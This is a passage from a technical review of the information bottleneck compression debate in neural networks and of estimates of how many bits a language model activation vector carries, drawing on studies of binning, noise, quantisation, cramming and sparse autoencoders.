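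Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase, which they called compression, to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the training method, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Early in training, most batches move the weights in similar directions. Once the errors are small, the differences between batches dominate and the weights move almost at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this random movement reduces each layer's information about the input as far as possible without raising the error. They believed that this compression was largely what kept networks from overfitting, which means fitting the training examples but doing badly on new ones.

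They did say that someone should check the result on larger problems. They also knew that exact mutual information can't distinguish a simple rule from a complicated one, and recommended adding a little noise to fix this.

### How saturation lowers the measured entropy

For almost all weights, exact counting gives every layer of this network the full 12 bits throughout training. The changes that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw must have come from the bins.

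Suppose a single tanh unit receives one of eight equally likely inputs, ±0.25, ±0.5, ±0.75 or ±1, and multiplies it by a weight before applying tanh. With 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, each bin is 0.067 wide, one boundary is at 0, and the top bin starts at 0.933.

| Weight | Activations for inputs 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | Binned entropy | Exact entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375, 0.05 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
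| 1 | 0.245, 0.462, 0.635, 0.762 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 8 | 0.964, 0.9993, 0.99999, 0.9999998 | 1 bit | 3 bits |

At a weight of 0.05, all the activations are close to zero. The four positive ones share the bin just above zero and the four negative ones share the bin just below, so the bins record only the sign. At a weight of 1, the activations spread out and each has a bin to itself. At a weight of 8, the unit is saturated, meaning tanh has flattened near its limits. The four positive activations are in the top bin and the four negative ones are in the bottom bin, so the entropy is back to 1 bit.

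The measured information rose and then fell, although all eight activations differed from one another the whole time. Training a real network produces the same rise and fall, because the weights usually start small and grow as the network learns to give decisive answers.

The lower figure has some meaning. At a weight of 8, the two largest activations are so close that a later unit would need a weight of about 80,000 to turn the gap between them into a difference of 1. But the network doesn't round its activations to 30 levels.

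### Networks with ReLU

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, first reproduced the two phases using the original code. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, so they had to choose a new range for the bins. They divided the range up to the largest activation at any point in training into 100 equal bins. In every ReLU layer, the measured information about the input only went up. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, using an estimator that adds a little Gaussian noise instead of binning.

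To explain the difference, they calculated the binned information exactly for one hidden unit with a Gaussian input. With tanh, the information rises as the weight grows, then falls towards 1 bit, because a saturated unit outputs values close to either -1 or 1 with equal probability. With ReLU, half of the inputs give exactly zero and the other half give outputs spread over a range that grows with the weight. If the bins have fixed width, each doubling of the weight eventually adds about half a bit, so there is no compression phase.

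Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause by training the networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples for every update and so involves no random batches. The tanh networks compressed just as before. The theoretical argument also had a gap. If the weights wander at random, it is uncertain which weights a training run will end with. But the information in a layer depends on uncertainty about the input when the weights are known, and there is no general reason why maximising the first uncertainty should maximise the second.

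Compression also did not reliably accompany good performance on new examples. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the strings overfitted while they compressed. Saxe and colleagues also studied networks with purely linear units, where they could calculate the information exactly after assuming a fixed amount of noise. The information about the input never fell in these networks, although some overfitted badly and others hardly at all.

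One of their experiments does support a weaker version of the original idea. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the target. The network's total information about the input rose throughout training, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the network was still learning the relevant inputs, not in a later phase. A network can therefore lose information about irrelevant inputs without its total information falling.

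The original authors replied while Saxe and colleagues' paper was still under review, in a public post described in *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021). They wrote that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did go through both phases. In response, Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and again found no compression with ReLU. Another group, Noshad and colleagues, later developed their own estimator and saw both phases in a ReLU network. By then, another plot could not settle the dispute, because each side could blame the other's estimator.

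### Noise that belongs to the network

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring networks in which the noise was part of the forward pass. They demonstrated the effect on one tanh unit with the four inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The unit had to separate 3 from the other inputs. As its weight grew, the four activations first moved apart, which would give 2 bits if all four could be distinguished. Then the activations for −3 and −1 merged near tanh's lower limit, which left 1.5 bits. When the activation for 1 merged with them, the unit's output only distinguished 3 from the other inputs, which left 0.81 bits. The information is actually lost here, because no later layer can remove the noise.

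They then trained the original network on the 4,096 strings with a noise level of 0.005. In the layer with three units, the information about the input rose until epoch 28, while the activation vectors spread out. It fell from around epoch 80, as the vectors gathered into clusters and the saturated units pushed these clusters into the corners of a cube. Most of the strings in a cluster had the same label.

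To check that the clusters caused the compression, Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty that kept the weights from growing, which prevented most units from saturating. The clusters didn't form, and apart from some early fluctuations the compression disappeared. This network classified 98% of new strings correctly, compared with 97% for the one that compressed, which is evidence against the idea that compression produces good performance.

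Clusters could also form without saturation. A version of the network with linear units compressed too, although its accuracy was only 89%. With ReLU there was almost no compression, because many strings collected at zero while others kept moving out along the positive axis, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

The size of the noise mattered even when the noise was part of the network. When Goldfeld and colleagues doubled the noise level to 0.01, the units still saturated and the clusters still formed, but the compression became very mild. Anyone who had run only this version would have reported that tanh networks barely compress. Strings that would end up in the same cluster were already hard to distinguish before the cluster tightened, so the tightening removed little further information.

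In large layers, binned entropy can fail to detect clustering. In an image network trained on MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit, one for negative activations and one for positive. Almost every one of the 10,000 test images still had its own combination of bins, so the measured entropy of every layer was about 13.3 bits at every epoch. Yet in the last two layers, the activations for images of the same digit had moved closer together, and most individual units in the third layer had lost entropy.

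### Bins that follow the activations

In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) thought that Saxe and colleagues' bins were a poor fit for ReLU because the largest activation could differ by a factor of a hundred between layers and between epochs. Suppose the largest activation in all of training is 100, and one layer's activations at some epoch are all below 1. With 100 equal bins, all of that layer's activations fall into the lowest bin, so the layer measures 0 bits even if its activations differ between inputs.

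For each layer at each epoch, they placed the bin boundaries so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values, which meant the bins varied in width. Eight such bins would give the tanh unit in the table 3 bits at all three weights.

These bins depend only on the order of the activations. A strictly increasing function preserves that order, so saturation can't lower the measured entropy unless rounding makes some activations exactly equal, in which case the network really has lost information. Chelombiev and colleagues found that such rounding often happened, even with 64-bit numbers, in which tanh rounds to exactly 1 for any input above about 19.

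They trained 50 networks for each activation function, on the same 4,096 strings. Some ReLU networks compressed, some only gained information, and some hardly changed, so their average curve was nearly flat. Tanh networks compressed most strongly, but networks with ELU, Swish and centred softplus, which don't saturate at both ends, also compressed on average. ReLU networks compressed consistently when training penalised large weights. Among individual ReLU networks, accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers.

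This refuted the view that compression requires a function like tanh. It also made the results harder to compare with earlier ones. Geiger points out that such bins are narrowest where activations cluster, so they are most sensitive to small differences where fixed bins would miss them.

### Networks with only 256 activation values

Lorenzen and colleagues wanted a measurement that required no bins or added noise, so they trained networks whose activations were limited to 8 bits. Throughout training, the computer rounded every activation to one of 256 evenly spaced values before passing it to the next layer. Two strings with the same rounded activations therefore gave the next layer identical inputs. This made the mutual information finite, and they could compute it exactly because they ran all 4,096 strings through the network.

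They trained 50 networks with each activation function for 8,000 epochs. The output layer compressed in every experiment. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the earlier hidden layers kept nearly all their information throughout. With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed. Both sides had been partly right, because compression could occur without any measurement error, but whether it occurred in the hidden layers depended on the activation function.

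Lorenzen and colleagues also trained ordinary networks without the 8-bit limit and measured each with 30, 100 and 256 bins. For tanh, 30 bins showed two clear phases in every layer. With more bins, the measured information rose, and several layers were so close to the maximum that they became indistinguishable. For ReLU, 100 bins reproduced Saxe and colleagues' result, but 30 bins gave impossible values, with a later layer having more information about the label than an earlier one.

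The number of bits per activation had a similar effect. Networks limited to 4 bits lost more information from layer to layer, and their plots resembled those made with coarse bins, but they also learned the task less well. Networks with 32 bits lost almost none. Limiting activations to 8 bits is therefore also a choice of tolerance, but it has the advantage that the network must work within that tolerance, so too coarse a choice hurts performance as well as reducing the measured information.

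On MNIST, the method worked only for networks with a very narrow layer. A network that passed each image through a layer of two ReLU units showed small compression phases, but it classified only about 90% of the images correctly. In wider networks, with accuracies above 95%, nearly all layers stayed at the maximum.

All five studies used the same 4,096 strings:

| Study | What made the information finite | Hidden layers with tanh | Hidden layers with ReLU |
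|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby | 30 fixed bins | Compression | Not tested |
| Saxe and colleagues | 30 fixed bins for tanh, 100 for ReLU | Compression | No compression |
| Goldfeld and colleagues | Noise in the network | Compression, unless a penalty limits the weights | Almost none |
| Chelombiev and colleagues | Bins adapted to each layer and epoch | Compression | In some runs, but not on average |
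| Lorenzen and colleagues | 8-bit activations | Compression in the last hidden layer only | No compression |

### What the plots show

Geiger's 2020 review covers most of this work and lists 20 sets of experiments in a table. Six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the five was by Schwartz-Ziv himself, who worked with Alemi on a theoretical model of infinitely wide networks.

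Geiger argues that many of these results don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different quantities under the same name. He imagines a layer of two units and 512 examples from four equally common classes, each forming a cluster. If every cluster fits into its own bin, the measured information is 2 bits. It is close to 0 bits if one bin is large enough to contain all four clusters, and 9 bits if the bins are so small that each example has its own. Two teams using different bin sizes could therefore disagree about whether this layer had compressed, even if both calculated correctly.

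Geiger interprets the plots as mostly showing geometric compression, not a loss of information. This compression can happen when the activation vectors gather into tight clusters, as they do when tanh units saturate, or when the whole set shrinks, as it tends to when training penalises large weights.

Some teams reported impossible values, which support this reading. In one network, a layer with 2 units fed into a layer with 12, and the wider layer had the higher measured information throughout training. A layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer it is computed from, but a wider layer can have a higher measured value because it has more combinations of bins to spread the inputs over.

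The evidence linking compression to good performance was also weak. Image networks whose layers kept every test image distinct still performed very well, so compression can't be necessary. Geiger finds the case against a causal link more convincing than the case for one.

Even so, he thinks the plots are worth making. They summarise the geometry of a whole layer in two numbers per epoch, and can show effects of a training method that don't appear in its accuracy. Overfitting, for example, often shows up as a rise and then a fall in information about the label, measured on new examples. The plots can show real information if the network's activations are discrete or if noise is part of the network, as long as there is enough data.

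This defence is reasonable, but it makes the plots one of several ways to study clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues also compared distances between examples of the same class with distances between examples of different classes. In their image network, this comparison revealed clusters that the binned entropy of whole layers did not.

### Measurements since 2025

Teaching materials now largely reflect these lessons. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still presents the two phases, but explains that finite values generally depend on an added choice such as bins or noise, and that binned estimates can track clustering. Researchers have also studied larger networks. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) mentions an analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image network, and *Learning is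 Forgetting* describes the training of language models as lossy compression.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated Saxe and colleagues' experiments with five activation functions. Using the standard binned measure, they found compression for tanh but not for ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus or Swish. Chelombiev and colleagues had found compression for Swish using adaptive bins, so the result for that function still seems to depend on the bins, although the experiments may have differed in other ways too.

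Westphal and colleagues propose to replace the information about the input with a measure based on synergy, the information that inputs give about a target only in combination. They define it as

I(X; Y) − the average over i of [I(X without xᵢ; Y) + I(xᵢ; Y)].

The small two-input network outputs 1 exactly when its inputs differ. Its synergy is 1 bit, because neither input alone gives any information about the output. If the output copied the first input, the synergy would be 0. With the new measure, which also gives more weight to correct predictions, all five activation functions showed compression.

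That makes the plots more consistent, but it doesn't settle the original question. The new measure describes how a network's inputs combine to determine its correct outputs. It gives one curve for a whole training run, not one per layer, so it can't show whether any particular layer has lost information. The calculation also still uses bins.

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) went further than Lorenzen and colleagues by limiting each activation to a single bit. Activations of 0 and 1 can't move closer together, so a fall in entropy means that more inputs produce exactly the same activation pattern.

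The estimate still requires enough data. A layer of d such units has 2^d possible patterns, and the estimate is reliable only if enough examples show how often each pattern occurs. By Nothnagel and Geiger's rule, 10,000 images are enough for about ten units, and 800 strings for about seven. In wider layers, nearly every example tends to have its own pattern, so the estimate approaches the logarithm of the number of examples.

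They apply the same criticism to Lorenzen and colleagues. A layer of eight 8-bit units has about 10¹⁹ possible states, and by their rule a reliable estimate could require 10³⁵ examples. This is a fair objection to the MNIST results, but it doesn't affect the results for the 4,096 strings, because Lorenzen and colleagues measured every possible input and didn't need to estimate anything.

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 binary networks on four datasets and focused on layers of up to ten units. Most of the networks compressed, and in a large majority of the experiments the entropy ended at least 25% below its peak. In one MNIST network with an accuracy of 96.8%, it ended only slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that by the end of training the layer produced roughly one pattern for each digit.

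Nothnagel and Geiger found no initial rise in information in the networks they examined most closely, where the entropy was highest at the first epoch. They suggest that the rise in earlier studies came from the bins. With small random weights, a tanh unit's activations are near zero and fall into a few central bins, as in the first row of the table for the single unit. In a binary network, the same weights produce a wide variety of patterns.

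They then compared the final entropy of each layer with the network's accuracy on new examples, across different random starts and different penalties on large weights. Higher entropy went with significantly higher accuracy in 12 of 19 comparisons and with significantly lower accuracy in four. The other three showed no clear relation. One explanation they offer is that a layer's entropy can be equally low whether it has dropped irrelevant details or failed to keep what the task requires.

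## How many bits a language model's activation vector carries

An activation vector in GPT-2 Small has 768 components and carries 12,288 bits, 249 bits or about 4 bits, depending on which of three defensible definitions is used. The choice of definition has practical consequences in a debate about whether language models should reason in vectors instead of text, because both sides argue from the number of bits a vector carries.

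### Tokens and vectors as channels

A language model that reasons step by step normally does so in text. It picks one token at the end of each forward pass and reads it back in at the start of the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector used to compute that choice has 4,096 components, which take up 65,536 bits in a 16-bit format, almost 4,000 times as much. Supporters of reasoning in vectors propose feeding such a vector back into the first layer in place of the token, so that the model can keep intermediate results that don't fit into one token. People could then no longer read the reasoning, which worries many safety researchers.

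This comparison leaves out another way a transformer passes information forward. Each layer computes two vectors from each token, called a key and a value, and stores them in a cache for use in processing later tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the key and the value have 1,024 components each in each of the 32 layers, which makes 65,536 numbers per token, or about a million bits in a 16-bit format. But the cache can't carry results from a late layer back to an early one, because each layer uses only its own keys and values. A chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers therefore has to pass through tokens, which are subject to the 17-bit limit.

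Exact mutual information doesn't help the supporters' case, because the cache and the final vector are deterministic functions of the text so far and contain no information that the text lacks. Feeding the vector back saves the model from recomputing its contents. This increases V-information, which measures what a reader with limited computation can extract, but not Shannon information.

Opponents reply that vectors accumulate noise. Each forward pass introduces small errors through rounding and imperfect training. Picking a token removes these errors if they are too small to change the choice, much as a digital relay cleans up a signal before passing it on. A continuous vector has no list of valid states to round to, so its errors carry over into the next pass. The model can also detect a wrong token and go back to it. Opponents accept that vectors are the better channel within a single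 pass, where noise stays small, but they worry about chains of hundreds or thousands of passes.

The supporters count bytes, which gives the most that the vector could store. The opponents in effect use a noise-based size that includes the noise accumulated over the whole chain. Suppose each pass adds an independent error of 1% of the activations' standard deviation, and later passes neither shrink nor amplify it. After 100 passes the error has grown to 10%, and the formula for Gaussian noise allows at most 3.33 bits per unit. After 10,000 passes the error is as large as the activations themselves, and the maximum is half a bit per unit. For 4,096 units, that maximum is still 2,048 bits, as much as 120 tokens carry.

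So noise of this kind doesn't by itself reduce the capacity of a vector to that of a token. But reaching the maximum capacity requires an error-correcting code spread over many units, which the model would have to learn. The plateaus found in trained models suggest that these models already correct some disturbances, though those experiments covered only single passes. If errors compound from pass to pass instead of just adding up, the estimate of 2,048 bits is much too high.

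Seventeen bits per token is also a maximum, and ordinary text carries far fewer. *Rate-Distortion Optimization for Transformer Inference* (De Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) reports a perplexity of 20.71 for GPT-2 Small on web text. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain, so each token carried, on average, about log₂ 20.71 ≈ 4.4 bits that the model could not predict.

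### Recovering text from one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured directly how much text a model can read out of one vector. For each text, they put an extra vector in front, where a token's vector would normally go. They started with random numbers and adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps to improve the model's prediction of each token in the text, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They counted a length as recoverable if the model ranked the right token first more than 99% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maximum recoverable length was 1,568 tokens.

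The number of tokens overstates the information in the vector, because the model could have guessed many of them anyway. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also calculated the information gain, which is how much the vector reduces the model's total surprise at the text:

information gain = Σ log₂ p(token | vector, earlier tokens) − Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens).

For passages from old books, the gain averaged 4,866 bits, about 7% of the vector's storage. It was 4,769 bits for fan fiction that appeared online after the models' release, and 4,541 bits for random words, although the longest recoverable random texts had only 792 tokens. The limit is therefore close to a fixed number of bits, and predictable text takes fewer bits per token.

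This resembles a packing count with an output-based tolerance. If every text of this kind has a vector that reproduces it, there must be roughly 2^4,866 vectors for which the later layers produce different outputs. This count is an extrapolation, since the researchers tested 50 texts of each length.

The result depends heavily on the model that reads the vector. Llama-3.2-1B and the older Pythia-1.4B both use vectors with 2,048 components, but the information gain was 2,120 bits for Llama and 793 for Pythia.

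In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the 99% threshold can be misleading. Kuratov and colleagues supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step, but a model writing freely has to continue from its own output. In one set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.1% of tokens right with those tokens supplied and 0.4% without them. The few errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, and when the model continued from its own output, they made everything after them wrong too.

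Tarasov and colleagues therefore required perfect reconstruction. They began with a vector for the first token alone, then extended the text one token at a time and readjusted the vector, stopping when they could no longer get every token right within a fixed number of steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, they reached an average of 1,438 tokens and 4,391 bits. The stricter standard reduced the number of bits by only about a tenth.

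All these figures are lower bounds, because a better search might find a vector that carries more bits. When Tarasov and colleagues made the search easier by writing the vector as a combination of 256 adjustable directions, the result for Llama-3.1-8B rose to 4,814 bits. For SmolLM2-1.7B it rose from 1,208 to 3,271 bits, although neither the model nor the size of the vector had changed.

Another of their experiments shows that some of the information about a text can be stored outside its vector. They built the vectors for 50 texts from one shared set of 256 directions, so only 256 numbers differed from text to text. When they trained the directions and numbers together, the gain for SmolLM2-1.7B was 2,566 bits per text. When they kept the directions and fitted only the 256 numbers to new texts, the gain fell to 36 bits, because the directions had adapted to the texts they were trained on.

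How many tokens a vector can hold also depends on the number of layers after it. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first one, two or four layers and briefly retrained each version to repair the damage. A single vector then held 97, 184 and 400 tokens, compared with 1,438 for the full model. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, though SmolLM2-1.7B did better with eight layers than with all 24.

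The 4,391-bit figure comes from artificial input vectors found by a long search, so it doesn't measure the content of an ordinary activation vector. Such a vector makes the model recite a text but doesn't give it a representation it can reason with. It also disrupts the model. Placing one before the original text cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the right continuation from 62% to 41%, even though the model could still read the text. On a test that required written answers, accuracy dropped to almost zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm.

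The vectors also seem to become more fragile as they hold more text. In one example that Tarasov and colleagues plotted, the region of nearby vectors that still reproduced the text almost perfectly shrank as the text grew longer. Kuratov and colleagues found that different random starts led to very different vectors for the same text. In every case they examined, vectors on the line between two of these produced errors.

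### Rounding activations to a few bits

Engineers round a model's activations to a few bits each, which is called quantisation, to make the model run faster and use less memory. If the model still works, the later layers didn't need the digits lost in rounding.

*PLoQ* (2026) describes the usual procedure for 4 bits. Each activation can take 16 values, evenly spaced between the smallest and the largest activation in the token's vector, so the step between neighbouring values is

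step = (largest − smallest) / 15.

One extreme activation can therefore make the rest much less precise. If a vector's activations lie between −1 and 1, the step is about 0.13. If one of them rises to 29 while the smallest stays at −1, the step becomes 2, and all the others get rounded to −1 or 1. The vector still takes 4 bits per component to store, but nearly all of its components can now take at most two values.

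Language models do have such outliers, and much of the research is about working around them. QuaRot rotates the activation vector before rounding, which spreads large values over many components. ResQ keeps an eighth of the directions at 8 bits and the rest at 4, an average of 4.5 bits per direction. *PLoQ* combines a fixed set of important directions with a few chosen for each prompt.

How well a model tolerates rounding depends on the method as well as the number of bits. *DualQuant* (2026) compares several ways of rounding the weights and activations of three Qwen models to 4 bits. In one 4-bit format, a competing method failed completely on all three models, while *DualQuant*'s method kept working.

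Keeping a model accurate is much harder at 2 bits. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) reports that rounding the weights and activations of Llama-3.2-1B to 2 bits without special training gave a perplexity of about 200,000, more than the number of tokens in its vocabulary. A gradual training procedure brought this down to 42.2. Because the weights were also rounded to 2 bits, we can't attribute all of the increase in perplexity to the activations.

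At 4 bits per component, a vector in Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16,384 bits, plus a little for the scale. This is a loose upper limit on the precision the later layers need, because a more efficient code could store the same rounded values in fewer bits. The limit applies to the copy of the vector that enters each matrix multiplication, but software usually keeps the running total between layers at higher precision.

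Researchers have measured the rounding error most precisely for cached keys and values. *RDKV* (2026) gives the average squared error as a share of the squared size of the original. For the values in Llama-3.1-8B, it is 0.313 at 2 bits, 0.0140 at 4 bits and 0.000049 at 8 bits. By the rate–distortion formula for Gaussian activations, those errors require at least

½ log₂(1/0.313) ≈ 0.8 bits, ½ log₂(1/0.0140) ≈ 3.1 bits and ½ log₂(1/0.000049) ≈ 7.2 bits.

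If the activations are roughly Gaussian, simple rounding therefore uses about one bit more per component than the theoretical minimum. The formula also predicts that four extra bits will reduce the squared error by a factor of 256, and increasing from 4 to 8 bits reduced it by a factor of 286.

At 4 bits, the typical error is √0.0140 ≈ 12% of the vector's length, many times larger than the shifts of about 1% that Khatri found when only the batch size changed. Models can evidently work with errors of this size, but they lose some performance. At an average of 3 to 4 bits, *RateQuant* (2026) recovers 50% to 75% of the performance lost to rounding by giving more bits to the parts of the cache where errors do more harm.

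Storing several components together can bring the average below 2 bits per component. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) compares methods that split the components into groups of eight and record which of K stored patterns fits each group best. This takes log₂ K / 8 bits per component, or 1.25 bits for 1,024 patterns, plus some data for each token. The figure excludes the memory used to store the patterns, which is reasonable when thousands of tokens share them but misleading for a single vector.

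### Descriptions built from a dictionary

Interpretability researchers use a different kind of code, in which each part should mean something. A sparse autoencoder lets them describe an activation vector by listing the active dictionary entries and their strengths. In 2024, Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the minimum description length principle to these lists and called the approach MDL-SAEs. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that this means judging an autoencoder by how short its descriptions are and how accurately it rebuilds the activations.

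If k entries out of D are active and each strength takes b bits, a simple list has a length of

k × (log₂ D + b) bits.

A vector with 768 components might be described by 65 active entries from a dictionary of 24,576, with 7 bits for each strength. Listing the active entries and their strengths takes 65 × (14.6 + 7) ≈ 1,400 bits, while storing all 768 components at 7 bits each takes 5,376. A better code could save about 300 of the 1,400 bits because the order of the entries doesn't matter.

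The precision of the strengths is a tolerance one has to choose, and at 16 bits each, the same list grows to almost 2,000 bits. Storing the dictionary at 16 bits per number takes about 300 million more bits, or 300 per token if spread over a million tokens. A larger dictionary lengthens every index, but it can still shorten the list if fewer entries have to be active. The list also leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild, so its length means little without a measure of how much that error harms the model.

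Bereska and colleagues use the same kind of dictionary to count features instead of bits. They add up each entry's activation strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries. This gives each entry a share pᵢ, and the number of effective features is

F = 2^H, where H is the entropy of these shares.

If a thousand entries have equal shares, F is 1,000. If one entry has 90% of the total and another has the rest, F is 1.4. The paper interprets F as the number of neurons the layer would need to give every feature its own neuron, so features must overlap in a layer with fewer than F neurons.

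In one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, 21,000 dictionary entries were active at least sometimes. The number of effective features is 5,600 in the paper's text but 10,000 in a figure caption, for what seems to be the same layer. Even 5,600 is about ten times the number of neurons the researchers compare it with.

Two layers can have the same F while their activation vectors carry different numbers of bits. Suppose a layer has 1,024 features of equal strength, and each input activates exactly one of them, with all equally likely. F is 1,024, and the vector carries 10 bits. If each of the 1,024 features is instead independently on half the time, F is still 1,024, but the vector carries 1,024 bits. The entropy H is the uncertainty about which feature a randomly chosen unit of activation strength belongs to, which differs from the uncertainty about the whole vector.

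The layer with one active feature at a time is an N-bit encoder, and two hidden units can encode any number of such inputs, so F neurons are necessary only if each feature must have its own.

However, F does not depend on scale, since doubling all the activation strengths leaves the shares unchanged. The tolerance depends on how the autoencoder is trained. Bereska and colleagues tested this on small networks with 64 hidden neurons. As they enlarged the dictionary, F levelled off if the penalty on activity was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak, because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer ones. They recommend comparing networks only when the autoencoders have the same settings.

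### Codes trained together with the network

De Andrade and colleagues wanted to run the first part of a language model on one device and the rest on another, so they had to send activation vectors between the two. In GPT-2 Small, each token's vector consists of 768 numbers of 16 bits each, or 12,288 bits in total. The best general-purpose compression program they tried on the unmodified model's activations reduced their size by less than 4%.

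They did much better by training the model and the code together. After a chosen layer, the sender rounds each activation to the nearest whole number. It also sends a short summary of 24 numbers per token, from which a second network predicts how likely each rounded activation is. A standard coding method then spends about −log₂ p bits on a value with predicted probability p, so well-predicted values cost almost nothing. Training minimises

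prediction error + λ × number of bits,

where λ sets how much accuracy the model should give up to save a bit. The rounding step is always 1, but the model can change the scale of its activations during training. It can therefore shrink the variations it doesn't need until they round away, and the effect on the output decides which differences survive.

When the model was split after the third of its 12 layers, 249 bits per token were enough for a perplexity of 20.74, compared with 20.71 for a model trained without a bit limit. Those 249 bits are about 2% of the original storage, or about a third of a bit per component. At 148 bits, perplexity rose to 21.91. These bit counts apply to models trained to work with few bits, so they don't measure what the vectors of the ordinary GPT-2 contain.

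Splitting the model later made the code longer. It took 356 bits after the sixth layer and 492 after the ninth, with slightly worse perplexity in both cases. De Andrade and colleagues explain the increase with the theory of V-information. The length of a code depends on how well the predictions match the true distribution:

bits used = entropy + cost of imperfect predictions.

Deeper layers can't increase the entropy, but they can arrange the activations in ways that a small prediction network finds harder to model. They also tend to spread the activations out, so more different whole numbers occur. Measures of this spread and of the activations' complexity both had correlations of about 0.96 with the length of the code. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers compared only three depths in each of four networks. In one network, an image network of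 a different type, the code became shorter with depth.

The entropy is much smaller than 249 bits. The sender could compress the text to about 4.4 bits per token, and the receiver could run the first layers and reproduce every activation, apart from rounding noise. The other 245 or so bits are needed only if the receiver doesn't redo this computation.

The 4.4-bit figure is an average over a whole text and assumes the receiver already has the earlier tokens. A single vector on its own can contain much more, because by Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem it almost always identifies everything before it. After 1,000 tokens, that is about 4,400 bits. This is close to the capacity of Tarasov and colleagues' input vectors, but only by coincidence. The 4,400-bit figure relies on exact counting, and nobody has shown that later layers could read the entire prompt from that one vector.

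### Compression during pre-training

*Learning is Forgetting* returns to the old question of whether networks first gain and then lose information during training, this time with language models. Binning every component separately would take too much memory for such models, so the researchers used a softer method. They rescale each vector to length 1, choose 100 random directions, and divide the vector among them according to how closely it points each way. The weight of direction i is proportional to

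exp(cos θᵢ / ε),

where θᵢ is the angle between the vector and the direction. The number ε acts as a tolerance. The researchers set it according to the width of the model, and for 4,096 components it is about 0.005. Averaging the weights over all tokens gives a distribution over the 100 directions. They divide its entropy by the maximum, so the result lies between 0 and 1, and average over layers. Repeating the calculation for tokens with the same recent context gives an estimate of mutual information.

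They applied this to the published training checkpoints of OLMo2 7B, using 10,000 text samples. The vectors first gained information about the tokens that followed. As the model's prediction error levelled off, they began to lose information about the tokens that came before. The 32-billion-weight version behaved similarly. The 1-billion-weight version completed the first phase but never lost much information about the preceding tokens.

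The researchers conclude that pre-training brings the vectors close to optimal compression, so that almost everything they keep about the preceding text helps predict what follows. Across 47 finished models, the ratio of information about the following tokens to information about the preceding ones correlated with benchmark performance (r = 0.52).

The word "optimal" is too strong. Under the theoretical bound, a vector can't have more information about the following text than about the entire preceding text. The measurements cover only the last one to four tokens, because longer sequences are too rare to count, and the bound doesn't strictly apply to such short stretches. The compression is also geometric, meaning that the vectors' directions came to depend less on the recent tokens. Exact counting would find almost no loss of information at any stage. The shift is still a real change in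 how the model arranges its activations, and the same method gives different results for large and small models.

None of this measures how many bits a vector carries, because with 100 directions no layer can score above log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, however much information its vectors contain.

### Comparing the figures

| Model and source | What is counted | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B in a 16-bit format | Storage | None | 65,536 bits |
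| Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits per component | Storage | Rounding to 16 levels; the loss depends on the method | 16,384 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Kuratov and colleagues | Information gain from an optimised input vector | 99% of tokens right, with correct earlier tokens supplied | 4,866 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tarasov and colleagues | Information gain from an optimised input vector | Every token right in free generation | 4,391 to 4,814 bits |
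| GPT-2 Small in a 16-bit format | Storage | None | 12,288 bits |
| Vector with 768 components, worked example | Length of a list of dictionary entries | 7 bits per strength; reconstruction error ignored | About 1,400 bits |
| GPT-2 Small retrained, third layer, de Andrade and colleagues | Average code length per token | Perplexity of 20.74 instead of 20.71 | 249 bits |
| GPT-2 Small retrained, ninth layer, de Andrade and colleagues | Average code length per token | Perplexity of 21.61 instead of 20.71 | 492 bits |
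| GPT-2 Small, text recomputed by the receiver | Upper limit on entropy per token, given the earlier text | None, apart from rounding noise | About 4.4 bits |
| Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues | Effective features | Dictionary size and sparsity penalty | 5,600 features |
| OLMo2 7B, *Learning is Forgetting* | Spread over 100 directions | Softness of the assignment | A score from 0 to 1 |

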